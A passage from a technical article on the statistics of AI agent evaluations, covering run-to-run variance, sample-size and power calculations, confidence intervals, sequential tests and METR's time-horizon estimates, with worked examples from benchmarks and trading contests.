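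*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the ICC with 64 runs per question. It used GAIA's 165 validation questions, which test reasoning, calculation and tool use, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6 percent of the time with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 was right 44.2 percent of the time with an ICC of 0.63. The paper concludes that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent.

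The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. The reported figures imply a w of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so two runs on the same question disagreed about 9 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 19 percent for GPT-5. GPT-4o failed so often that its results could vary little. GPT-5's ICC is higher because the differences between questions grew even more than the differences between runs. Evaluators who report an ICC should therefore also report w.

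Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. On FRAMES, GPT-5 scored 77.3 percent and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5 percent, but GPT-5 had the lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74), so by their rule the gain is doubtful. But with 64 runs of each question, the difference has a standard error from run-to-run variation of only about 0.7 points, so a lead of nearly 14 points on those 50 questions is too large to be luck between runs. A low ICC is a good reason to run each task more times, but not to reject a result once the evaluator has done so.

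More runs don't make up for too few questions, though. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's 95 percent interval is 28 to 60 percent. Treating all 1,664 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 42 to 47 percent.

The ICC is easy to overestimate. With few runs, each task's observed average still contains luck, which makes the tasks look more different than they are. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a study of agents that evolve, uses the standard correction for this problem, which is to subtract w/m from the variance of the averages. Mustahsan and colleagues omit this correction, and their estimates fall as runs are added. For GPT-5 on the hardest questions, the estimate falls from 0.69 with two runs to 0.63 with 64. They infer that hard tasks need at least 32 runs before the ICC settles, but applying the correction to their GPT-5 figures gives 0.63 with either two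 or 64 runs. For GPT-4o, which had few successes on those questions, the corrected estimates are 0.20 with two runs and 0.30 with 64, so two runs are not always enough.

### Repeating one configuration

Studies can also measure variance between agent configurations, rather than between tasks. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied how much the prompt explained, how the agent reasoned, how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer, how long it could run and how large its model was. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on every task, for a total of 8,640 runs. About 54 percent of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration and 46 percent from changing it.

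The 54 percent figure covers three of the four tasks and only the completed runs that clearly beat a trivial answer. With all completed runs on those tasks included, it rises to 61 percent. Across all four tasks, 19 percent of runs ran out of time and have no score. The figure also depends on which settings Wiedmann and colleagues chose to vary. The instruction to check the answer had the smallest effect, and if they had varied only that, almost all the variance would have been noise.

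The noise also differed between configurations. On the redshift task, agents without a full recipe failed to beat a trivial answer in most completed runs, and repeated runs often gave different results. With the recipe, every completed run matched the score of the specialist model the task was built around. A measurement of noise may therefore no longer be accurate after the prompt changes.

### Shocks shared by a batch

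A condition shared by all the runs in a batch can shift their results together. Anthropic showed this by varying memory and processor limits on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8 percent of runs to fail under the strictest of six settings, 2.1 percent with three times the resources, and 0.5 percent without limits.

Tripling the limits prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of those runs would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further reduced errors by another 1.6 points but increased successes by almost 4. The extra resources let agents solve tasks that had been out of reach, for example by installing large software packages, so the limits had become part of what the test measured. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with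 ten runs each.

If two companies use different limits, more runs won't remove the effect on their scores. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the evaluator has matched the configurations. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. That version gives every task an eight-hour time limit and has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous one.

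Evaluators differ in how they treat crashed runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* sorts failures by cause and excludes those due to infrastructure, such as a dead sandbox or exhausted credit, before computing variances. Mustahsan and colleagues counted every timeout as a wrong answer, since a user would experience it as one. It isn't always clear whether the infrastructure or the agent is responsible for a failure. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models ran out of memory while installing a standard set of data-science packages, whereas others wrote their own code for the mathematics and needed far less memory. Excluding those crashes would hide a real difference between the models.

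Shocks that come and go, such as heavy traffic on a server, are easier to detect. The evaluator runs the same agent in separate sessions and checks whether the scores differ by more than variation within tasks would explain. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the unchanged agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another, a difference of 1.2 points. Variation within tasks alone would give this difference a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so there was no sign of a shock. Two sessions can't rule out a small one, though.

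### When mixed models help

With one agent and the same number of runs for every task, averages and the formulas above are enough. Real data are often less tidy. Some tasks have ten runs and others two, or several agents have attempted overlapping sets of tasks in different sessions. A mixed model can estimate all the components together from such data. For results that are either pass or fail, a simple version is

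log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + agent + task + session,

where p is the chance of success in one run and μ is a constant. The agent term is a fixed effect, a separate number for each agent under comparison. The task and session terms are random effects: the model treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates how wide those distributions are. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1.

Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the mixed model gave similar scores to plain averaging but narrower confidence intervals. The intervals are narrower because of extra assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions, which the evaluator has to check. The benchmarks consisted of questions rather than long agent tasks, so the gain may be larger or smaller for agents. The components can also reveal differences in consistency. In an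 example from NIST's summary, a set of models scored about 83 percent on both simple table questions and logical fallacy questions, but their answers to each table question were more consistent. For small data sets, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a Bayesian framework for models of this kind, in which the evaluator also states in advance which values are plausible.

Claims about a model rather than a complete agent have another source of variance, the scaffold, which repeated runs can't reduce. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted mixed-effects models to 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They measured reliability as the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores expected over infinitely many similar conditions. On nine of the benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete agents, but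 between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, adding infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the uncertainty came from having tried just two scaffolds.

Few agents in these data had attempted the same task more than once, so Hardy and colleagues could not use the mixed model to separate a lucky run from a task that happened to suit a particular combination of model and scaffold. Separating the two requires repeated runs of the same agent on the same task.

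### A pilot of identical runs

Before comparing two agents, an evaluator should compare one agent with itself. *SPRING-5* (2026) tests methods that rewrite the documentation of an agent's tools, and it includes comparisons in which both sides had identical documentation. About one in eight of these counted as a win, so a single win in this test was weak evidence that a new method worked.

*SPRING-5* recommends measuring the noise directly by rerunning the unchanged baseline. Noise can also be estimated without extra runs, from cases where a method happens to leave the documentation unchanged, but then which tasks get an estimate depends on chance.

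A small pilot can be enough to estimate how much results vary between runs. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent twice on each of 100 tasks, and the two results differ on 20 of them. Two runs disagree with probability 2w, where w is the average variance between runs of the same task, so w is about 0.10. The score from one round of 100 tasks then has a standard deviation of √(0.10/100), or 3.2 percentage points, and the difference between two rounds has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If a rival agent with similar variation leads by 5 points after one round each, that is very weak evidence that it is better. The estimate is rough, because 20 disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 13 to 29 percent, which puts the standard deviation of one round between 2.6 and 3.8 points.

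Comparing scores from the two days can reveal shocks. If Thursday's score were 12 points higher than Monday's, luck within tasks would be unlikely to explain the gap, and the evaluator should look for a change in the servers, the model version or the time limits. A shock matters less if both agents run side by side in every session, as in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, because a shock that affects both equally doesn't change the difference between their scores.

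The pilot should include every agent in the comparison if the budget allows. A pilot with only GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions would have given a value of w less than half that for GPT-5, leading the evaluator to plan too few runs. If only one agent is affordable, one that solves about half the tasks is usually the cautious choice, since results can vary most at that success rate.

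## Deciding how many runs are needed

The evaluator can use the standard deviation from the pilot to calculate how many runs are needed. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between rounds, as in the median configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, an evaluator needs about 9 rounds of each agent to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, testing two agents would take about 9,000 runs for the 2-point gain and 36,000 for the 1-point gain.

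### The formula for two agents

Suppose two agents each complete n rounds, and every round's score has standard deviation σ. Each agent's average has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has standard error SE = σ√(2/n). The difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Now suppose the true gain is Δ. The observed difference varies around Δ, and in 80 percent of tests it exceeds Δ − 0.84·SE. For 80 percent power, that value has to reach the limit for significance:

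Δ − 0.84·SE ≥ 1.96·SE.

Inserting SE and solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)².

With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, n is 8.8, or 9 rounds. With Δ = 1 it is 35.3, or 36 rounds. Halving the gain quadruples the cost. Bjarnason and colleagues applied the formula to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their data:

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
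|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 rounds | 36 rounds | 51 rounds |
| 2 points | 2 rounds | 9 rounds | 13 rounds |
| 5 points | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |

A stricter standard requires more rounds. Detecting the 2-point gain at the median σ takes 15 rounds for 95 percent power, and 20 rounds for a significance level of 0.001 with 80 percent power.

The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes that the evaluator knows σ. An evaluator who has to estimate σ from the same rounds needs a t-test, which sets a higher threshold when there are few rounds. For the 2-point gain, this only raises the number of rounds needed from 9 to 10. But with two rounds of each agent, the power to detect a 5-point gain drops from the intended 80 percent to about 45 percent. The evaluator also needs 56 percent more rounds if the true σ is 25 percent higher than the pilot's estimate.

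These rounds measure performance only on the tasks in the benchmark. Suppose a new agent is 2 points better on average over all bug reports, but its gain varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. With a sample of 500 tasks, the standard error is still 20/√500, or 0.9 points, however often the evaluator repeats them. Even with endless rounds, the power to show that the agent is better on bug reports in general would be only about 61 percent.

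### Comparing success rates

When each run simply passes or fails, the success rate itself determines the variance. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ with the same power and significance, each agent needs

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent runs, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The term with 1.96 uses p̄ because the null hypothesis gives both agents the same rate. Telling 60 percent from 70 percent takes 356 runs per agent. Telling 60 from 80 takes 82, and telling 60 from 65 takes 1,471.

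If the evaluator knows the no-skill rate exactly, as with a program that chooses at random, only the agent's score varies. The evaluator then needs 182 runs to show that an agent with a 70 percent success rate beats a known rate of 60 percent.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculates that, for coding agents repeating a single task, detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, while separating different agents built on the same model would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. By the formula for average scores, 21 runs are enough to detect a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Studies often use far fewer runs. Wiedmann and colleagues used five per configuration and report that their 95 percent intervals remained wide. With five runs, such an interval extends 1.24 standard deviations to either side of the average.

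A few runs can still reveal a big problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* found early on that a prompt cache, which saves money by reusing earlier computation, worked for one agent on one model and failed on another.

### How long a fund's record has to be

For a fund, the sample size is a number of years. Instead of a gain in points, the calculation uses the information ratio, which is alpha divided by the residual volatility (the standard deviation of the returns that the factors leave unexplained). Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, note that their method, which relies on the Sharpe ratio's link to the t-statistic, also applies to information ratios. With a yearly ratio,

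t = information ratio × √years.

For a manager with a true ratio of 0.5, the expected t-statistic therefore reaches 2 after 16 years. Luck moves the actual t-statistic up or down by about 1, so the manager has only about an even chance of passing the test at that point. For 80 percent power, the expected t-statistic has to be 2.80, which takes (2.80/0.5)², or about 31 years.

Few investors wait that long. Morgan Stanley's *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* covers nearly 1,900 American stock funds over the three years to March 2020. Their average information ratio was −0.20, and the best quarter averaged 0.87. Over three years, a ratio of 0.87 gives a t-statistic of only 1.5, so even a typical fund in the best quarter had not shown skill by the usual standard. Morgan Stanley contrasts funds with casinos, whose edge on one roulette bet is 0.027 standard deviations but grows a thousandfold, to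 27, over a million bets. An evaluator who can run an agent many times is in a similar position to the casino.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, asked how long a record must be before its Sharpe ratio is significantly above a chosen threshold. The answer is the minimum track record length, which López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives as

MinTRL = 1 + [1 − γ₃·SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 · SR²] · [z / (SR − SR*)]².

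Here SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, SR* is the threshold and z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. The skewness γ₃ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis γ₄ is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are more common. With normally distributed daily returns, an observed yearly ratio of 0.5 must be sustained for 10.8 years to count as better than zero. This is less than 16 years because we test only for positive skill, which lowers the limit from 2 to 1.645.

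Skewness and kurtosis can greatly change how much data is needed. López de Prado describes a fund with two years of monthly returns and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If its returns were normal, 15 months would have been enough. But its skewness is −2.4 and its kurtosis is 10.2, which raises the minimum to 35 months, 11 more than the fund has. A strategy or trading agent that makes small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a large loss can look excellent until that loss occurs.

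The minimum track record length treats the observed Sharpe ratio as the true one and ignores statistical power. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list ignoring power among five common errors in using Sharpe ratios. An investor who evaluates a manager with a true ratio of 0.5 after 10.8 years will fail to detect the manager's skill about half the time.

### Intervals for small samples

Evaluators of long agent tasks may have only 20 runs. They can't detect a small difference with so few, but they can report how uncertain the success rate is. There are four common ways to compute a 95 percent interval from s successes in n runs:

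- The Wald interval is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), where p̂ = s/n. It relies on the normal approximation and takes the standard error from the observed rate.
- The Wilson interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n) of p̂. It also relies on the normal approximation, but computes the standard error separately for each candidate rate.
- The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities. It leaves out a rate only if that rate would give a result as high as the observed one, or as low, less than 2.5 percent of the time.
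- The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely, updates this with the data, and takes the middle 95 percent of the resulting Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution.

They give these results, in percent:

| | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 56 to 94 | 85 to 105 | 100 to 100 |
| Wilson | 53 to 89 | 76 to 99 | 84 to 100 |
| Exact | 51 to 91 | 75 to 100 | 83 to 100 |
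| Bayesian | 53 to 89 | 76 to 99 | 84 to 100 |

The Wald interval fails for success rates near 0 or 100 percent. After 19 successes in 20 runs, it includes rates above 100 percent. After 20 successes, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that 20 runs can prove an agent never fails. It also has zero width after 20 failures, which on a dangerous task would look like proof of safety. An agent with a true success rate of 95 percent will succeed in all 20 runs 36 percent of the time, and the Wald interval then excludes the true rate. Overall, the 95 percent Wald interval contains this agent's true rate only 64 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and 98 percent for the exact interval. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

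Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks with known true success rates. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also did poorly, and resampling 20 successes can never produce a failure. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Their main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the Wald intervals.

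*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports similar simulations for 15 to 100 items, including subsets of real benchmark results. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions, but in Arawjo's tests an adjusted Wald interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

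All four formulas assume independent runs, so their intervals are too narrow when the runs repeat a few tasks but the claim is about other tasks too. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking results repeatedly and stopping as soon as p is below 0.05 makes an agent without skill more likely to pass. If an evaluator plans 100 runs and checks after every 20, such an agent passes at least one of the five checks about 14 percent of the time. With ten evenly spaced checks, the figure is about 19 percent. If the evaluator keeps adding runs until the result is significant, the agent will eventually pass. Confidence intervals have the same problem. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language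 Models* that an ordinary interval keeps its guarantee only if the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance.

Evaluations often end early. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read price charts, mentions budget limits, interim results and providers withdrawing a model as reasons. A sequential test allows for this because its error rate holds no matter when the evaluator stops.

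Many sequential tests use e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money held by an evaluator who starts with 1 dollar and bets before each run that the agent will beat the no-skill comparison, at odds that would be fair if the agent had no skill. If the agent has no skill, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. If that chance were higher, the evaluator could stop at 20 dollars and end up with more than 1 dollar on average. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every run and declare skill as soon as it reaches 20 dollars. For a significance level α, the threshold is 1/α.

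For example, suppose the no-skill success rate is 50 percent and the evaluator wants to detect a rate of 80 percent. The evaluator can set the bets using the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each result is under the two rates. A success multiplies the winnings by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a failure by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The bet is fair because, for an unskilled agent, the average of 1.6 and 0.4 is 1. Seven successes in a row bring the winnings to 1.6⁷, or 26.8, and the evaluator can stop. With one early failure it takes ten runs (1.6⁹ × 0.4 = 27.5), and with two it takes 13.

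If the agent's true rate is 80 percent, this test stops by the tenth run 40 percent of the time and by the twentieth run 73 percent of the time. The fixed test from earlier, with 20 runs and a threshold of 15 successes, has a power of 80 percent. The sequential test is slightly less powerful at 20 runs, but it often ends much sooner, and the evaluator may continue past 20 if the result is still unclear. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) gives the average length as the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth of the log winnings per run, plus a correction. Here the main term is 3.00/0.193, or 15.5 runs, and the correction brings the average to about 17.

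With these odds, the winnings tend to shrink if the agent's true success rate is below 66 percent. An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time has skill, but the test will probably never detect it. The evaluator can bet on a smaller advantage, though winnings then take longer to build up, or can adjust the bets to the results so far, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* does. Adjusting is allowed as long as the evaluator sets each bet before the run it applies to.

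Low winnings don't show that an agent lacks skill, but the evaluator can also choose to stop testing when winnings fall to a lower limit. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test has both an upper and a lower limit. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that without the lower limit, the test is the same as the likelihood-ratio bet above.

E-values also make it easy to add data later. If Monday's runs give an e-value of 4 and Tuesday's give 6, the combined e-value is their product, 24, even if the evaluator ordered Tuesday's runs only because Monday's looked promising. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) contrasts this with p-values, which lose their validity when the decision to continue depends on the data. The bets must still be fair given everything that came before. If several runs share a task or a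 session shock, betting on each run separately would count the same luck several times. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* handles related results by betting once on each group's average.

Hsu and Shekhar use the same idea to build an interval that stays valid at every moment. They run a separate bet against each possible value of the model's average score and keep the values whose bets have not reached 1/α. They also tried to shrink the interval faster by choosing informative questions, but choosing questions at random sometimes worked better.

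Robotics researchers already use sequential tests because trials with a physical robot are expensive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares two robot control programs and uses more trials when their success rates are close. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such comparisons to scores other than pass or fail.

### More tasks or more runs

With a budget of R runs, an evaluator can run R tasks once each or fewer tasks several times. If each task gets m runs, there are R/m tasks, and the variance of the average score for a claim about all similar tasks is

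(τ² + w/m) / (R/m) = (m·τ² + w) / R,

where τ² is again the variance between tasks and w the variance between runs of one task. The w term depends only on the total number of runs, while the τ² term grows with m. The best choice is therefore m = 1. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives this for coding tasks that a program rewrites into many equivalent versions, so that a new version is always available. With 1,000 runs and both variances at 0.10, as in the earlier illustration, 1,000 tasks run once give a standard error of 1.4 points, and 100 tasks run ten times give 3.3.

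The argument depends on a new task costing no more than another run of an old one, which is rarely true if an expert has to write and check each task. It also applies only to the average score. One run per task can't show how consistent the agent is, so an evaluator who wants to measure pass^k or w has to repeat at least some tasks.

If the set of tasks is fixed and the claim covers only those tasks, every task needs runs, but some need more than others. The best division, called Neyman allocation, gives each task a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its results. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of 30 tasks out of 100 and always gets the same result on the other 70. With 1,000 runs spread evenly, the standard error of its overall success rate is 0.9 points. If all the runs went to the 30 uncertain tasks, it would be 0.5 points.

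The evaluator doesn't know in advance which tasks those are. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) first runs a small pilot on every task and uses the results to divide the remaining runs. The pilot results can still count towards the final score, but pooling all the runs of a task would bias that score. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on a task will pass both of two pilot runs 64 percent of the time. If the evaluator then stops testing that task, the agent's score on it stays at 100 percent. To avoid this, the paper averages the pilot runs and the later runs separately, then combines the two averages with weights fixed beforehand.

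The choice of tasks can matter as much as the number. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public results using only part of each benchmark and measured the share of comparisons between agents that stayed unresolved. With 75 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports, the share fell below the target of 25 percent when the selection had to include at least one task from every software project. It stayed above the target when each project's minimum was proportional to its size. On SWE-bench Verified, 90 percent of the tasks were needed to meet the target, so an evaluator could save only about a tenth of the cost by leaving tasks out.

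## Learning more from a few long runs

Many long tasks are too expensive to run as many times as the sample sizes above require. If one run takes a day, an evaluator may have time for only five runs of each agent. A t-test then has 80 percent power only if the agents' true averages differ by about two standard deviations. To detect a smaller difference with the same power, the evaluator has to combine runs of different tasks or remove some of the luck from the scores before comparing them.

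### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out how long a task an agent can complete. With step accuracy p, the success rate falls to s after

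H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99 percent accuracy, the success rate reaches 50 percent after 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent accuracy after 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, which a test of single steps could easily miss, therefore lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

Real agents don't meet these assumptions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that their accuracy changes during a long task, and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. An agent that makes one error per 100 steps but repairs nine in ten of them makes only one fatal error per 1,000 steps, so it completes 100 steps about 90 percent of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes progress on long tasks mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. *LEAD* (2026) cites evidence that larger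 models make fewer errors per step, but that these errors still compound. However, its own experiments use puzzles without tools, whereas a coding agent can run its tests and notice that something is wrong.

Errors also cluster. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten an agent understands its instructions and errs on 0.1 percent of steps, while in the tenth it misreads them and errs on 9.1 percent. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but the agent now completes 100 steps 81 percent of the time, instead of the 37 percent expected if errors were independent, because most of the errors fall in runs that would have failed anyway. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful null model but not an established law. It describes outcomes as bimodal, meaning that a run either goes well or derails catastrophically, and says researchers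 can't yet reliably predict which. An evaluator who can run the agent in this example only five times has a 59 percent chance of never seeing it misread its instructions.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, runs each task only a few times, so it pools results from tasks of many lengths. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it, not by how long the agent takes. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent attempts every task six times. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

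For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how fast success declines as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of 1.2 hours and 30 percent of the time on tasks of 48 hours. Every run helps fit the curve, so a failure on a one-hour task also affects the estimate for ten-hour tasks. But the estimate depends on the curve having the right shape.

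METR computes the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the data at three levels. It first draws from about 80 families of similar tasks at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, and runs within each chosen task. It fits the curve to this new data set, records the horizon, and repeats the process. The middle 95 percent of the recorded horizons form the interval. Resampling only the runs would make the interval much too narrow, because it would ignore the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

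These are some of the 2026 estimates, in hours:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

The first four come from the January update by METR (2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had modestly raised recent models' horizons, so the January figures for the strongest models are probably a little high.

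The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the suite has few tasks it can't do. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation. Adding long tasks narrows the interval a lot. When METR raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. More runs of the old tasks could not have done this. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

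The intervals also leave out some uncertainty. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent later. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

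The human times are uncertain too. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have times from people who completed them, and the rest are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is more robust, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

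In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyse METR's data and object that its fitted curve treats all runs as independent, an assumption they call "certainly wrong". On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One of METR's alternative models assumes that runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.1 beyond what the task's length explains. Under that assumption, eight runs give only as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.1), or 4.7, independent runs. The bootstrap largely accounts for this correlation because it resamples whole tasks, but the fitted curve does not.

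METR found, as did Nguyen and Fithian, that giving all models the same slope β predicts results on unseen tasks better than estimating β separately for each. Evaluators with only a few runs of a new agent can therefore take β from older agents' data and use the new runs to estimate only its horizon h. Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

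### A simulated year and a live season

Pooling works when there are many tasks, but some evaluations consist of one very long task, such as running a business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent operates a simulated vending machine. Although each sub-task is very simple, the agent's performance often gets worse as the run goes on. The benchmark's successor, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year.

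Each complete run counts as one independent result, even if it covers 365 days of sales, because each day's results depend on earlier days. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. For example, an agent that forgets to reorder in March may have nothing to sell in April.

Suppose an agent earns $1,800, $2,000, $2,000 and $2,200 in four simulated years and loses $500 in a fifth, when it stops restocking. The average is $1,500, with a 95 percent interval from about $100 to $2,900. Even this wide interval is doubtful, because the t-test behind it assumes roughly normal results, and these fall into two groups. Reporting the five results individually, along with the share of runs that derailed, is more informative. That share is 1 in 5, with an exact 95 percent interval from 0.5 to 72 percent, so five runs can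 show that an agent sometimes derails but give only a very rough estimate of how often.

In a live contest there may be only one run. Nof1, an AI lab, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, with the same prompts for all. The first season of this contest, Alpha Arena, lasted just over a fortnight, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*, and ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

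| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Qwen3 Max's gain of 22 percent is weak evidence of skill. If luck typically moves a trading account by 5 percent a day, returns after 16 days have a standard deviation of about 5 × √16, or 20 percentage points. The best of six independent traders who break even on average would then finish about 25 percent up. The 5 percent is an assumption, but a modest one for trading with borrowed money in a volatile market. The six actual returns varied more than it implies, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* also warned that early successes "may be the result of luck".

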